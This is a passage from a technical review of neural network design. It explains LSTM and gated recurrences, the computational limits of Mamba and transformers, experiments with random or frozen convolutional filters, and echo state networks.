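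$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$

Along this path, the factor from one cell state to the previous one is exactly 1, so the product over 100 or 1,000 steps is also 1.

A constant error carousel without gates is hard to train. The same incoming weight has to admit relevant inputs and later keep out irrelevant ones, so it receives conflicting updates during training. The outgoing weight has a similar problem, because it has to make the stored value available at some times and keep it from disturbing other units at others. The input and output gates resolve these conflicts because their values depend on context.

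The constant flow also depends on how the network learns. A cell's content affects later gates and candidates through the hidden state, and those routes have factors of their own. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cut off the backward signal where it leaves a cell, and could show constant flow only for this truncated gradient. They presented the LSTM as an architecture "in conjunction with an appropriate gradient-based learning algorithm". (In a few experiments with the full gradient, they saw no significant difference, since the signal outside the cells faded quickly anyway.)

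In one of their tests, each sequence starts with one of two symbols, and the network must predict the same symbol at the end. A conventional recurrent network succeeded in about 78% of trials when the gap was 4 steps, and in none when it was 10. The LSTM succeeded in every trial with a gap of 100 steps.

The original cell could not reset itself, because neither of its gates acted on the old content. To clear a cell that holds 5, the network would have to add exactly −5. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber avoided the problem by resetting the network's activity after every sequence, which doesn't work for a continuous stream with no marked ends. If the inputs add 0.1 at each step, the cell holds 10 after 100 steps. In the version that passes the cell's content through tanh, the slope of tanh at 10 is about $10^{-8}$, so the gradient still vanishes.

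Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that the standard LSTM failed on continuous versions of benchmark tasks it could otherwise solve. Their forget gate multiplies the old content by $f_t$, and with it the LSTM solved these tasks easily. The gate also brings back a product of factors. Along the direct path through the cell, the signal that survives from step $k$ to step $T$ is

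$$f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{k+1}$$

If the forget gate is 0.99 at every step, 0.37 of the signal is left after 100 steps. At 0.9, the cell does no better than the simple network above. The forget gate lets the network control how fast the signal fades in each cell at each step.

### Deriving gates from stretched time

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed gates to work around an obstacle, whereas Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derived them from a requirement about time. If one network handles a sequence well, another network of the same design, possibly with different weights, should handle a slowed version of that sequence in the same way, even if the slowing is uneven.

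1. Treat the simple network as a process in continuous time, $\frac{dh}{dt} = \tilde h - h$, where $\tilde h$ is the state that the usual tanh update would produce next. Moving forward in steps of length 1 gives back that update.
2. Slow the input by a constant factor $\alpha$, such as 0.1 if a new character arrives only every ten steps. The state should follow the same path at a tenth of the speed, so the whole right-hand side is multiplied by $\alpha$. In steps of length 1, this becomes $h_t = (1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha\,\tilde h_t$. A simple network can't reproduce this update exactly, but a "leaky" network with a learnable $\alpha$ can.
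3. If the speed varies, $\alpha$ must vary too. Nobody knows the speed in advance, so the network has to estimate it from the input with a learned function $g_t$:

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,\tilde h_t$$

4. Time only moves forward, so $g_t$ must be positive, and the step-by-step approximation needs it to stay below about 1. A sigmoid has this range. Giving each unit its own $g_t$ lets the network follow several timescales at once.

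The result is a gated network with nearly the same form as the GRU, where $g_t$ is the input gate and $1-g_t$ is the forget gate. The weights inside the tanh stay the same at every speed, so only the gates have to adapt.

The derivation doesn't produce an output gate. It also covers only slowing down, because a network can't recover events that happen between its steps. The architecture only makes a good $g_t$ possible, and training still has to find it.

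Tallec and Ollivier tested the argument by having networks output the previous character of a random sequence, which is trivial at normal speed, and then repeating each character several times. Once the sequence was moderately stretched, simple networks did clearly worse than gated ones. Leaky networks were perfect only when every character had the same number of repeats, while gated networks were also perfect when the number varied. This closely fits the theory, and the task contains no other difficulty that could explain the differences. However, the learned gates only partly carried over to unfamiliar speeds. When Tallec and Ollivier trained networks on up to 50 repeats and tested them on about ten times as many, accuracy fell from 100% to around 75%.

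### Starting values as part of the explanation

The same argument yields a rule for the gates' starting biases. A unit whose gate stays near $g$ retains information for about $1/g$ steps. To remember for $T$ steps, an LSTM therefore needs a forget gate near $1-1/T$ and an input gate near $1/T$, which corresponds to biases of $b_f = \log(T-1)$ and $b_i = -b_f$. Tallec and Ollivier draw a different timescale for each cell:

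$$b_f \sim \log\big(\mathcal{U}([1,\,T_{\max}-1])\big), \qquad b_i = -b_f$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution and $T_{\max}$ is the longest dependency the designer expects. They call this chrono initialization. The table shows what different starting biases do if the other inputs to the gate average out to zero:

| Forget bias | Forget gate | Memory, in steps | Signal left after 100 steps |
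|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.7 | $2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| 2 | 0.88 | 8.4 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 |

All four rows describe the same architecture. The usual advice had been to start at 1 or 2, which suits fairly short dependencies.

Changing only these biases made an LSTM of 128 units much better at learning to reproduce ten characters after a delay of 500 or 2,000 steps. It also learned seven times faster on a task that requires adding two marked numbers from a sequence of 750. The benefit nearly disappeared on ordinary text (1.37 bits per character against 1.38), probably because short-range dependencies dominate in such text. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the rule severely over-emphasises long-term dependencies unless $T_{\max}$ is controlled carefully.

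The LSTM's wiring alone therefore does not fully explain its success. The starting biases are weights, but the designer sets them before training, based on an estimate of the task's timescale.

### What different recurrences can compute

Gates control how long a memory lasts. The way each update combines the old state with the new input determines what a network can do with that memory. Theorists study this with state-tracking tasks, in which the input lists a series of changes and the network must output the final state. In the parity task, each 1 flips a light switch and each 0 leaves it alone. In a harder task, the input lists swaps among five balls and the network must output where each ball ends up.

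A recurrent network with a nonlinear update can solve both tasks at any length with one layer, even without gates. But it must finish each step before it starts the next, which makes training on long sequences slow. Many recent designs therefore use a linear update:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

When gates set $A_t$ from the input, this is a gated linear recurrence. Two consecutive linear updates combine into one, so a computer can merge many pairs of steps at once, then merge the results. Mamba, a well-known design of this kind, uses a diagonal $A_t$, so each number in the state has its own multiplier. The older S4 uses the same $A$ at every step. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also train in parallel. They have no state that is updated step by step, and learned attention determines how much each element of the input draws on the others.

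*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows what these designs give up. The proof uses two classes of problems, defined by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of simple logical units, and its depth is the number of operations that must happen in sequence.

- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input. The number of units may grow moderately with input length, and a unit may check whether at least some number of its inputs are on. Parity is in this class, since it only requires counting the ones.
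- **NC¹** lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, so an input a thousand times longer needs about ten more rounds of some fixed number of operations. The five-ball task is among the hardest problems in this class, so a constant-depth solution to it would give one for every other problem in NC¹.

Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody had proved it when the paper appeared. Earlier work had placed transformers within TC⁰, and Merrill and colleagues prove the same for S4 and Mamba, assuming numerical precision that grows only slowly with input length. Constant-depth circuits can compute both the powers of one matrix needed to unroll S4 and the products of ordinary numbers needed to unroll Mamba. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no S4, Mamba or transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-ball task at every length. This limit does not apply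 if $A_t$ can be any matrix that depends on the input.

Mamba's standard form fails even at parity, for a different reason. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give a solution with one number as its state. It starts at 0, and the update is

$$h_t = \begin{cases} -h_{t-1}+1 & \text{if } x_t=1\\ h_{t-1} & \text{if } x_t=0\end{cases}$$

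For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the state is the parity at each step: 1, 0, 0, 1. This solution needs a multiplier of −1, but Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1. With such multipliers, a long run of ones moves the state steadily in one direction until rounding makes successive values identical, and the state is then the same for odd and even counts.

For a general matrix, the condition concerns its eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales certain directions. Grazzi and colleagues prove that parity requires a negative or complex eigenvalue. Counting in threes requires a complex one, which corresponds to a rotation, because the sign flip from a negative eigenvalue can only alternate between two states. The multiplier must also depend on the input. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) explains that a diagonal linear network with fixed negative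 multipliers also fails at parity.

Replacing each multiplier $s$ with $2s-1$ extends the range to −1 without adding computation. Grazzi and colleagues trained both versions of Mamba on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 256. The change raised the parity score from 0.000 to 1.000, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The theorem assumes exact multiplication. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows that rounding can let Gated DeltaNet, another gated linear recurrence, tell odd from even counts without negative eigenvalues. The paper still attributes differences in what versions of this network can track to their eigenvalues, not to gating.

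A plain tanh network can in principle track any finite system, but Mamba can't track all of them, even though it has gates. Gates help mainly by making long memories learnable, so their success is evidence that architecture and training work together.

### Representing a solution and finding it

Proving that a network can represent a solution does not show that training will find it. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that their LSTM training couldn't learn parity over 500 steps, but that they could solve the task quickly by drawing random weights until a network classified every training sequence correctly. Gradient descent gets almost no guidance on parity, because a network that misses a single bit does no better than chance. They stressed that guessing weights works only on very simple problems and becomes infeasible when a task needs many weights or very precise ones.

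Grazzi and colleagues found the same gap with sLSTM, a newer nonlinear variant of the LSTM that can represent any finite system. Its best score on arithmetic with remainders was 0.787 in their runs, and they couldn't reproduce the 1.00 that its inventors had reported.

Failures are harder to interpret when the theory is incomplete. Merrill and colleagues trained several architectures on tasks with 60 possible states. A simple one-layer recurrent network learned every task at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences grew, both on a task like the five-ball one and on an easier task inside TC⁰. For the easier task, it is unclear whether these architectures can't express a solution with a fixed number of layers, or whether they can but training doesn't find it.

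The 2026 benchmark paper separates the two possibilities more clearly. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can represent every finite state-tracking task. A version with 275 million parameters, trained directly on sequences of up to 256 updates, including swaps between variables, learned them perfectly. It stayed accurate up to roughly ten times that length, but not at 64,000 updates, the longest length tested. A model of the same design and size trained on general text instead performed at chance on the swapping tasks, even on the shortest sequences.

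## Experiments on convolutional networks with random or frozen weights

In 2009, Kevin Jarrett and colleagues built an image classifier with a single convolutional layer and left its filters at random values. With a trained linear readout on top, it recognised 53% of the pictures in Caltech-101, a set of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object. Training the filters as well raised the score only to 54.2%. If a gap that small were typical, reading (c), that trained weights add little, would be nearly right. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) quote these figures, call the result anomalous and try to explain it.

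### Why random filters can detect patterns

Their explanation concerns a simple unit. It slides a filter $f$ across a patch $x$ of the image, squares every response and adds up the squares, which is a form of pooling:

$$p(x) = \sum_{i,j} (f * x)_{i,j}^2$$

One might expect a unit with a random filter to respond most to a patch that looks equally random. Saxe and colleagues prove that it responds most to a sinusoid, a regular pattern of light and dark stripes. The proof lets the filter wrap around at the edges of the patch, and it uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites any patch as a sum of sinusoids of different frequencies:

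1. Let $X(\omega)$ be the strength of frequency $\omega$ in the patch and $F(\omega)$ its strength in the filter. Convolution simply multiplies the two at each frequency.
2. A sum of squares is the same whether one adds over positions or over frequencies (with suitable scaling), so $p(x) = \sum_\omega |F(\omega)|^2\,|X(\omega)|^2$.
3. Fix the overall contrast of the patch, so that the $|X(\omega)|^2$ add up to 1. The response is then a weighted average of the filter's squared strengths.
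4. An average is largest when all the weight falls on the largest value. The best patch therefore contains only the filter's strongest frequency.
5. The formula ignores the phase of the sinusoid, meaning where the stripes begin, so shifting the stripes doesn't change the response.

A filter with weights 3 and −1 slides around a ring of four pixels. Its squared strength is 4 for uniform brightness, 10 for a wave that goes once around the ring, and 16 for pixels that alternate between light and dark. For the alternating patch (½, −½, ½, −½), the squared filter responses sum to 16. For a single bright pixel (1, 0, 0, 0), which contains all frequencies equally, they sum to 10. Shifting the alternating patch by one pixel changes the sign of each response, so the sum of squares is still 16.

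Almost any random filter has one strongest frequency, so the architecture makes it respond most strongly to stripes of a certain width and direction. If that frequency is zero, the filter responds most to uniform brightness instead. A bank of random filters covers many widths and directions.

For ordinary convolution, which doesn't wrap around, Saxe and colleagues prove that some sinusoid comes within $4k^3\lVert f\rVert^2/n$ of the best possible response, where $k$ is the width of the filter $f$ in pixels and $n$ is the width of the patch. But no response can exceed $k^2\lVert f\rVert^2$, so the bound is uninformative unless the patch is more than four times as wide as the filter. In the networks they tested whose filters moved one pixel at a time, the patch was at most three times as wide. The theorem therefore gives a plausible mechanism for those networks, but doesn't guarantee that a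 sinusoid comes close to the best response.

They also tested the mechanism by replacing the convolution with local connections that had a different random filter at every position. They compared convolutional and control versions of 11 architectures on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and NORB, a set of photographs of toys from many angles under varied lighting. The convolutional versions did better by an average of 3.8 points on NORB and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10.

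That narrowly satisfies the test for reading (a). A linear classifier on the raw greyscale pixels of CIFAR-10 scored 28.2%, and the best random convolutional network scored 53.2%. Weight sharing seems to account for only one or two of those 25 points. The rest must come from the local filters, squaring, pooling and large number of features that both kinds of random network have.

Training improved every architecture Saxe and colleagues tried. The best trained network on greyscale CIFAR-10 reached 59.5%, about six points above the best random one, even though they cut the final stage of its training to 80 steps to save time. On the full NORB task the difference was smaller. A random network with 48 filters reached 95.2%, compared with 96.1% for a trained network of nearly the same design and 94.4% for an ordinary trained convolutional network. The random network's design still depended on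 training, though, because Saxe and colleagues took it from the best performer in an earlier study of trained networks.

Their most useful finding may be that an architecture's score with random weights predicted its score after training. On both datasets, the three architectures that scored best with random weights included the one that scored best after training, and selecting them would have taken roughly a thirtieth of the computing time. Some networks with random weights also beat trained networks whose filter and pooling sizes suited the task less. This supports reading (b), since architectures that are good before training tend to stay good after it.

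### Deeper networks and harder data

All of these networks had one layer of filters. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared random and learned filters on colour CIFAR-10 with up to three layers. For each depth they tried several filter sizes and numbers of channels and kept the best:

| Convolutional layers | Random filters | Learned filters | Gap |
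|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 68.1% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 74.6% | 83.3% | 8.7 |
| 3 | 74.8% | 89.3% | 14.5 |

With one layer, the gap is about as small as the one Jarrett and colleagues found, but it widens as layers are added. A third layer adds 6 points if its filters are trained and 0.2 if they aren't. Arora and colleagues' kernels, which also have fixed features, levelled off at about 77% on the same dataset.

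A likely reason is that random layers preserve information without separating the classes. Gilbert and colleagues prove that, if the input is a sparse combination of the filters, a random convolutional layer with pooling retains enough information to reconstruct the input approximately. They also cite a proof by Raja Giryes and colleagues that networks with random Gaussian weights preserve the geometry of their inputs. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog start out close together, they probably stay fairly close after three random layers, so the readout can distinguish them little better than it could after two, whereas training can move them apart.

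Random filters did much worse on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, fixed the first few layers of an eight-layer network at random values and trained the rest. The network reaches 57.5% accuracy when fully trained, but accuracy fell quickly with one and two random layers and was near chance with three or more.

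That collapse probably exaggerates how bad the random features are. With three random layers the training loss never converged, and Yosinski and colleagues think that other layer sizes or starting values could do much better. They also found that freezing can hurt even when the frozen weights are good. They took a fully trained network, froze its lower layers, and retrained the upper ones from random values on the same task. With one or two frozen layers, accuracy returned to its old level. With four or five it didn't, even though the original upper weights had worked well with those same frozen layers. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and gradient descent couldn't recover that fit by training only the upper layers.

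Frozen trained layers worked better than frozen random ones, even when the trained layers came from a very different task. Layers trained on man-made objects and reused for natural ones, or the reverse, lowered accuracy by up to 25 points, and random layers lowered it more.

A trained network can overfit a small dataset, which makes random filters look better by comparison. Yosinski and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the result on Caltech-101. When they cut ImageNet from 1,300 to 250 pictures per class, their fully trained network's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%. With 100 per class, the network learned nothing. The 1.2-point gap on Caltech-101 may therefore reflect a shortage of training data as much as the quality of random filters.

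### Fitting a network to a single image

Dmitry Ulyanov, Andrea Vedaldi and Victor Lempitsky introduced the deep image prior in 2018. It repairs a damaged picture without learning from any other pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, cite it as a demonstration that "randomly weighted CNNs" provide good assumptions for removing noise, filling holes and adding resolution. That description is easy to misread, because the weights are random only at the start. The method solves

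$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; E\big(f_\theta(z);\, x_0\big), \qquad \hat x = f_{\theta^*}(z)$$

where $x_0$ is the damaged picture, $z$ is a block of random numbers that never changes, and $f_\theta$ is a convolutional network with weights $\theta$ that turns $z$ into a picture. To remove noise, $E$ is the squared difference $\lVert f_\theta(z) - x_0\rVert^2$. To fill a hole, it counts only the pixels outside the hole. To add resolution, it compares $x_0$ with a shrunken copy of the output. Gradient descent fits all the weights of the network, though to one picture only.

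For noise removal, a perfect fit would be useless, since it would reproduce the noise. The method works because the network reproduces edges and textures long before it reproduces noise, and the user stops it in between. A simplified calculation shows how the architecture can cause this. As long as the weights don't move far, the error that remains in a given pattern $i$ after $t$ steps is proportional to

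$$(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda_i$, which depends on the architecture, measures how much small changes to the weights can move the output towards that pattern. Suppose $\eta\lambda_i$ is 0.01 for an edge and 0.0001 for a speckle of noise. After 500 steps the network has reproduced 99% of the edge and 5% of the speckle. After 50,000 steps it has also reproduced 99% of the speckle. If gradient descent adjusted the pixels instead of the weights, $\lambda_i$ would be the same for every pattern, and no stopping time would separate the picture from the noise.

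The deep image prior is strong evidence of an inductive bias. The network is trained only on the damaged picture, so anything else it contributes to the repair comes from its design and from the choice of when to stop training. It is no evidence that a network can do without trained weights, since its weights are fitted to that picture.

### Rebuilding filters from random ones

Gavrikov and Keuper fixed the spatial filters, which combine neighbouring pixels, at random values and trained the rest of each network. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 and several similar networks lost between 3.2 and 8.2 points of accuracy, but the smaller ResNet-18 lost 35.3.

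The two designs differ in what follows a spatial convolution. ResNet-50 has a 1×1 convolution there, which mixes the channels at each position without looking at neighbouring positions. ResNet-18 goes straight to another 3×3 convolution. Suppose that random filters $W_j$ process an input $X$ and that a 1×1 layer then combines their outputs with trained weights $v_{ij}$. Because convolution is linear, the sum can move inside:

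$$\sum_j v_{ij}\,(W_j * X) = \Big(\sum_j v_{ij}\,W_j\Big) * X$$

The two layers together act as one convolution whose filters are weighted sums of the random ones. A 3×3 filter on a single channel consists of nine numbers. Nine random filters of this kind are almost certain to be linearly independent, so weighted sums of them can produce any such filter.

With $c$ input channels, rebuilding an arbitrary 3×3 filter takes $9c$ random filters. A typical 3×3 layer in ResNet-50 has only $c$ filters, and the normalization step and threshold before the 1×1 layer break the exact equivalence. The layer can therefore rebuild some filters but not all, which is consistent with the moderate loss.

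Gavrikov and Keuper tested this explanation by adding a 1×1 layer directly after every spatial convolution in a variant of ResNet-18, with nothing in between. They also varied how many random filters fed each output of the 1×1 layer. These are the ImageNet accuracies with frozen spatial filters, next to 72.6% for the unmodified network with everything trained:

| Random filters per output | Accuracy |
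|---|---|
| No 1×1 layer added | 37.9% |
| 1 | 61.3% |
| 8 | 71.3% |
| 64 | 72.5% |

The pattern matches the algebra well. In a layer with as many outputs as inputs, nine random filters per output are enough to build any 3×3 filter. Eight are nearly enough, and they close most of the gap. With 64, the frozen filters no longer limit what the layer can compute.

On CIFAR-10, a small frozen network with 128 random filters per output scored 91.9%, slightly higher than the fully trained original's 91.6%. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute this to regularization, since filters built from random ones are less able to overfit. But when they put normalization and a threshold before the 1×1 layer, as most networks do, trained filters did better, scoring 94.7% to the frozen filters' 93.3%.

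Larger filters are harder to rebuild from random ones. A 9×9 filter has 81 numbers per channel, so it takes more random filters to span all the possible filters of that size. Trained 9×9 filters also vary mostly near their centre, while random filters, and sums of them, vary equally everywhere. Freezing the filters hurt performance more as filter size grew, but with enough random filters the loss disappeared at every size tested.

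### Eight filters from trained networks

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) also froze the spatial filters, but used non-random ones. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* studies depthwise separable networks, in which each spatial filter processes a single channel and 1×1 layers do all the mixing between channels. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern network of this kind, has 6,624 spatial filters of 7×7 pixels. Babaiee and colleagues replaced these with copies of only eight filters, kept frozen apart from a trainable constant added to each, and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. It reached 82.7% accuracy. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) reports averages over three runs of 82.7% with the frozen filters and 82.8% with trainable ones.

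The eight filters came out of trained networks, in four steps:

1. Babaiee and colleagues collected the spatial filters of publicly available trained models.
2. They trained a small network to compress each filter to a single number and rebuild the filter from it. Fifty evenly spaced numbers then gave fifty candidate filters.
3. They replaced every filter in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest candidate, rescaled and shifted to fit. Then they removed candidates one at a time, always dropping the one whose loss hurt accuracy least.
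4. They added close variants of the ten best candidates and repeated the removal until eight were left.

Both the candidates and the choice among them depended on training. The eight filters summarize very compactly what earlier networks had learned, and the experiment shows that a new network doesn't need to relearn it.

Replacing the filters of an already trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the paper's eight chosen filters lowered its accuracy from 83.0% to 76.7%, while eight random filters lowered it to 0.1%. The other weights had adapted to the old filters and were not retrained, so this control doesn't show how well a network would do if it trained with eight random filters from the start. Gavrikov and Keuper's results suggest that such a network might do far better than 0.1%.

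The frozen filters helped most on small datasets. On 2,040 training pictures of flowers, a small ConvNeXt reached 66.0% accuracy with all its filters trained and 77.7% with the eight frozen filters. On 3,680 pictures of cat and dog breeds, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 66.4%. On the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, the frozen filters did slightly worse, at 96.3% against 96.9%. One can read the gains on small datasets as transfer learning, since the filters carry over something that earlier networks learned from far more pictures.

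Lindeberg and colleagues came close to showing that a designer could have written these eight filters down without any training. Six of them resemble simple differences between neighbouring areas, one sharpens and one blurs. All are similar to filters that theorists had derived mathematically, and to receptive fields in the visual cortex. Filters built from such formulas reached 82.5%. But the researchers fitted the widths in the formulas to the eight learned filters, used a fully trained network to choose the type of filter for each channel (nearly two thirds got the blur), and started the other weights from a pretrained model.

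*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, an earlier paper by the same group, argues that filters in such networks stay general even in deep layers, whereas Yosinski and colleagues had found that deep layers become specialised. Both may be right, because a depthwise filter contains only the spatial part of a layer. The specialisation could be in the 1×1 weights, which all of these experiments trained.

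### How much was still learning

The number of weights in each group follows from the standard designs of these networks. The counts below are in millions and rounded:

| Network on ImageNet | Fixed | Trained | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random spatial filters | 11.3 | 14.2 | 3 to 8 points |
| ResNet-18, random spatial filters | 11.0 | 0.7 | 35 points |
| ResNet-18 variant, 8 random filters per output | 88 | 12 | 1.3 points |
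| ResNet-18 variant, 64 random filters per output | 700 | 90 | 0.1 points |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, eight chosen filters | 0.3 | 28.3 | 0.1 points |
| Yosinski and colleagues' network, three random layers | 1.2 | 60 | nearly everything |

In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the frozen filters are about 1% of the weights. The result is evidence that these filters can be nearly the same everywhere, but it has little bearing on whether the other weights need training.

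The contrast between the two ResNets also mixes two differences. ResNet-18 lacks the 1×1 layers that could recombine random filters, and it has only a twentieth as many trained weights left as the other ResNet, most of them in the final readout. Adding 1×1 layers changes both. With eight random filters per output, the variant trains about as many weights as the original ResNet-18 has in total, and with 64 it trains almost eight times as many. These networks still learn, but they learn the weights that combine the filters instead of the filters themselves.

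In the last row, Yosinski and colleagues fixed only 2% of the weights, and the network still failed, so the share of fixed weights is not enough to predict the result. Fixing a few weights can be harmless or can make the network fail, depending on whether later layers can compensate and whether training gets them to do so.

Jonathan Frankle, David Schwab and Ari Morcos went to the other extreme in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2021). Batch normalization is a step that rescales each channel $x$ to a standard mean and spread over the current batch of examples, then applies two trainable numbers:

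$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{s} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the batch. Frankle and colleagues trained only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and left every other weight at its random starting value, including the readout. A standard ResNet-18 has 9,600 such numbers, less than 0.1% of its weights. Very deep residual networks trained in this way reached 82% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the right class was among the network's five best guesses for 32% of pictures. Training the same number of weights chosen at random elsewhere in the network did much worse.

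Of all the experiments with partly frozen networks, this one is the most favourable to random filters, because so few parameters are trained. However, those few can have a large effect. A $\gamma$ near zero switches off a whole channel, and training did this to about a third of the channels. Training thus selects useful random features and discards the rest, and is related to methods that select individual connections among random weights. The accuracy is also far below that of fully trained networks, especially on ImageNet.

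It also affects how to read the table from Gilbert and colleagues above. Their "random" networks had a trainable scale and bias for each channel, which they added to avoid tuning the size of the random filters. The 74.8% may therefore come partly from training these parameters, not just the readout.

### An untrained network that beat a trained one

A study by Lee and March (2026) illustrates that an untrained baseline can change the interpretation of a result but can also mislead. They built *PISCES*, a small convolutional network, to detect disturbances in the solar wind, such as shocks and clouds of magnetised gas thrown out by the Sun. The network compresses an hour of measurements and then reconstructs them. If the reconstruction is poor, the hour counts as unusual.

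Lee and March used average precision to measure how well the resulting scores ranked the hours that contained known events. Higher is better, and a random ranking would get about 0.12. The best trained network reached 0.365, while the established methods they tried got between 0.18 and 0.25.

They then reset the weights to random values and left the rest of the system alone:

| Configuration | Average precision |
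|---|---|
| Trained, mean of 11 runs | 0.306 |
| Untrained, mean of 4 runs | 0.337 |
| No network at all | 0.341 |
| Trained, with shortcuts weakened after training | 0.376 |
| Untrained, with shortcuts weakened | 0.337 |

The untrained networks did better on average than the trained ones, though the difference was statistically marginal ($p=0.054$). Ten of the eleven trained runs fell below the untrained mean. On its own, this result might look like evidence that architecture matters more than weights.

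The third row rules that out. An untrained PISCES network outputs almost nothing; in the two runs that Lee and March checked, the output had less than half a percent of the input's energy. The reconstruction error is therefore almost identical to the input, so the score measures how far the solar wind is from its usual values. Averaging the squares of the standardised measurements gives the same information without a network and ranks the hours slightly better, so the convolutional structure contributed nothing to the untrained score.

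The first comparison hid an effect of training. The network's shortcuts carry detail directly from its early layers to its late ones, so it could reproduce unusual hours too well. Weakening the shortcuts after training, by an amount chosen on separate data, raised the average to 0.376 and improved all eleven trained runs. The same change did not help the untrained networks. Lee and March devised this fix after seeing results on the test data, so it needs testing on new data.

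## Experiments on recurrent networks with random weights

Leaving a recurrent network's weights random is an established engineering method called reservoir computing. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) traces it to two models from the early 2000s, Herbert Jaeger's echo state network and the liquid state machine of Wolfgang Maass and colleagues. In both, a large recurrent network (the reservoir) keeps its random starting weights, and only a linear readout is trained.

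*Overview of Reservoir Recipes* (Lukoševičius and Jaeger, 2007) reports that recurrent networks with random weights outperformed fully trained ones on many tasks. This supports reading (c), that trained weights add little, less strongly than it might seem, because the trained networks of that period were a weak baseline. Vanishing gradients made them hard to train on long sequences.

### How a reservoir stores its input

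An echo state network works as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tilde h_t &= \varphi(W_{\text{in}}\,x_t + W h_{t-1})\\
h_t &= (1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha\,\tilde h_t\\
y_t &= W_{\text{out}}\,[x_t;\,h_t] + b
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W$ are random and fixed, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the state changes. Training fits only $W_{\text{out}}$ and $b$, by ordinary linear regression, so it doesn't require backpropagation through time.

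A reservoir with two units shows how the state holds recent inputs. Set $\alpha=1$, leave out the nonlinearity, and feed the same input to both units. At each step, unit $a$ multiplies its old value by 0.5 and unit $b$ multiplies its old value by −0.5, and both then add the input. After the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 they hold 1.625 and 0.375. Subtracting one from the other cancels the current input and leaves mostly the previous one:

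$$a_t - b_t = x_{t-1} + \tfrac14 x_{t-3} + \tfrac1{16}x_{t-5} + \dots$$

If all inputs are 0 or 1, this difference is at least 1 when the previous input was 1, and at most ⅓ when it was 0. A readout with weights 1 and −1 can therefore always recover the previous input. Real reservoirs usually have hundreds or thousands of units, which lets the readout recover more of the past.

The method needs the echo state property, which means that after enough steps the network's state must depend only on the inputs, not on its starting state. In a linear reservoir this depends on the spectral radius of $W$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. With a spectral radius of 0.5, as in the example, an input from 20 steps ago keeps about a millionth of its original strength. At 0.95 it could keep 36%, and above 1 the effect of the starting state can grow without limit. In nonlinear reservoirs, a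 spectral radius below 1 usually gives the echo state property but doesn't guarantee it. Designers therefore draw the weights at random but tune their overall scale.

### Chaotic time series

The best-known success of reservoirs is a 2004 result by Jaeger and Harald Haas on the Mackey–Glass equation, a standard test of chaotic prediction:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{0.2\,y(t-17)}{1+y(t-17)^{10}} - 0.1\,y(t)$$

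The network receives 3,000 steps of the series while regression fits the readout. It then runs on its own predictions, and the usual score is its error after 84 steps, relative to the spread of the series. Schmidhuber, Wierstra and Gomez report in *Evolino* that the echo state network improved on all other methods by up to three orders of magnitude. With 1,000 units, its error was about 0.00006.

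So random recurrent weights can provide excellent features for some tasks. The result is weaker evidence about recurrence itself, because non-recurrent networks given a window of past values also model this series very accurately.

Researchers still use reservoirs for problems of this kind. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a tutorial review, cites applications to turbulent convection, climate predictability and digital twins, and *Online training of Echo State Networks to predict chaotic dynamical systems* (2026) continues the work on predicting chaotic systems. Some researchers now design the reservoir instead of drawing it at random. *Sector-Ring Linear Reservoirs* (2026) assigns different decay times to different sectors of a reservoir, and *Rethinking Reservoir Pruning* (2026) cites a finding that minimal deterministic reservoirs learn chaotic dynamics better than random ones.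 That finding favours structure over randomness, although choosing the weights by design replaces part of what training would otherwise do.

### The bias towards recent inputs

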